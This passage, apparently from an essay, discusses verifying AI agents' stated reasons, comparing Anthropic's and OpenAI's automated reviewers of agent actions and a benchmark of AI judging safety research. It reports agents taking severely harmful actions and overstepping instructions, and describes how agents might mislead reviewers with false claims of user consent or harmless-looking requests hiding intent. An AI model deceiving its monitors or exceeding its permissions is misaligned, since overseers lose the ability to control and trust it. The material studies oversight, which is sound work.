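These experiments suggest a way to check an agent's stated reason for a request. A company can restart the agent in a situation where that reason is false and see whether the request changes, which nobody can do with a human employee. Suppose an agent asks for network access to install a package. If it asks again when restarted with the package already installed, the stated reason probably wasn't why it asked.

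The incidents were unusual because the models worked for 10 hours or more on hacking exercises with their filters off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the test. The worst model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. But Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and 30% is still too high to accept an agent's reason without checking it.

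### Whether the reviewer should see the reason

Anthropic now uses an AI model to review many of Claude Code's actions. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, not the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the designers feared that the agent would talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something.

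The designers also tested showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The reviewer then performed worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The set had only 52 cases, and the designers describe adding both kinds of text together, so the agent's explanations may not account for the whole decline. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about requiring written justifications, because this reviewer seems to decide better without them.

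Without the text, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that tries to cancel a particular job looked up the job's name or made it up. The reviewer also missed 17% of the 52 cases. In most of the misses that the designers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An earlier approval of a similar action could mislead it, much as earlier acceptances misled NASA's reviewers.

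OpenAI's reviewing agent, by contrast, sees the exact request, the requesting agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, according to *Auto-review*. Trębacz and colleagues report that this reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. They also found ways to mislead it, and warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. The two companies used different test cases, so their results don't show which design is better.

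OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it received, a higher share than Claude Code's human users approved. Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of how carefully anyone is reviewing, and planting bad requests is a better one. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved.

When the reviewer in OpenAI's system refuses a request, it sends the agent a written rationale and an instruction to find a safer approach or ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues found that the agent then reached an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases. People who refuse overrides could respond to their colleagues in the same way.

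### Whether AI can judge a justification

Deciding whether a reason justifies a risk is a different task from blocking a dangerous command. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgment by asking AI models which proposal in a pair was better AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for human experts was 77%.

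Almost all the models did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The human figure of 77% comes from favourable conditions. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that the experts had discussed, felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussions and this filtering, estimated agreement was 53%. A person who reviews a difficult override alone may therefore do much worse.

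Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the remaining 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question in such pairs. An AI reviewer that did the same with override forms would favour requests that respond neatly to every field, which is what AI-drafted requests do best.

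Checking a form for missing facts or copied text should be easier, and the cover-letter study has direct evidence on part of this. On a small sample, Galdin and Silbert found that their model's grades, including those for boilerplate, agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades agreed with each other. They also used simple software to compare each proposal with the same freelancer's other applications, and treated it as copied if less than 4% of the text would have to change to match one of them. A company could run both checks on override forms and return any that fail before a person reads them.

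But the same study shows that after ChatGPT's release, a proposal could score well for being tailored without telling the employer anything about the freelancer. A model can also reword last year's renewal request enough to pass a copying check. A check that compares the form with other records would be harder to fool, because software can look up whether the ticket exists, whether the end date has moved since the last renewal and whether the network connection is closed.

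No published test appears to measure how well AI models catch false statements on override forms. A company could run one by planting forms with a wrong end date or an invented ticket among the real requests, then comparing how many of these forms its AI reviewer and its human reviewers send back.
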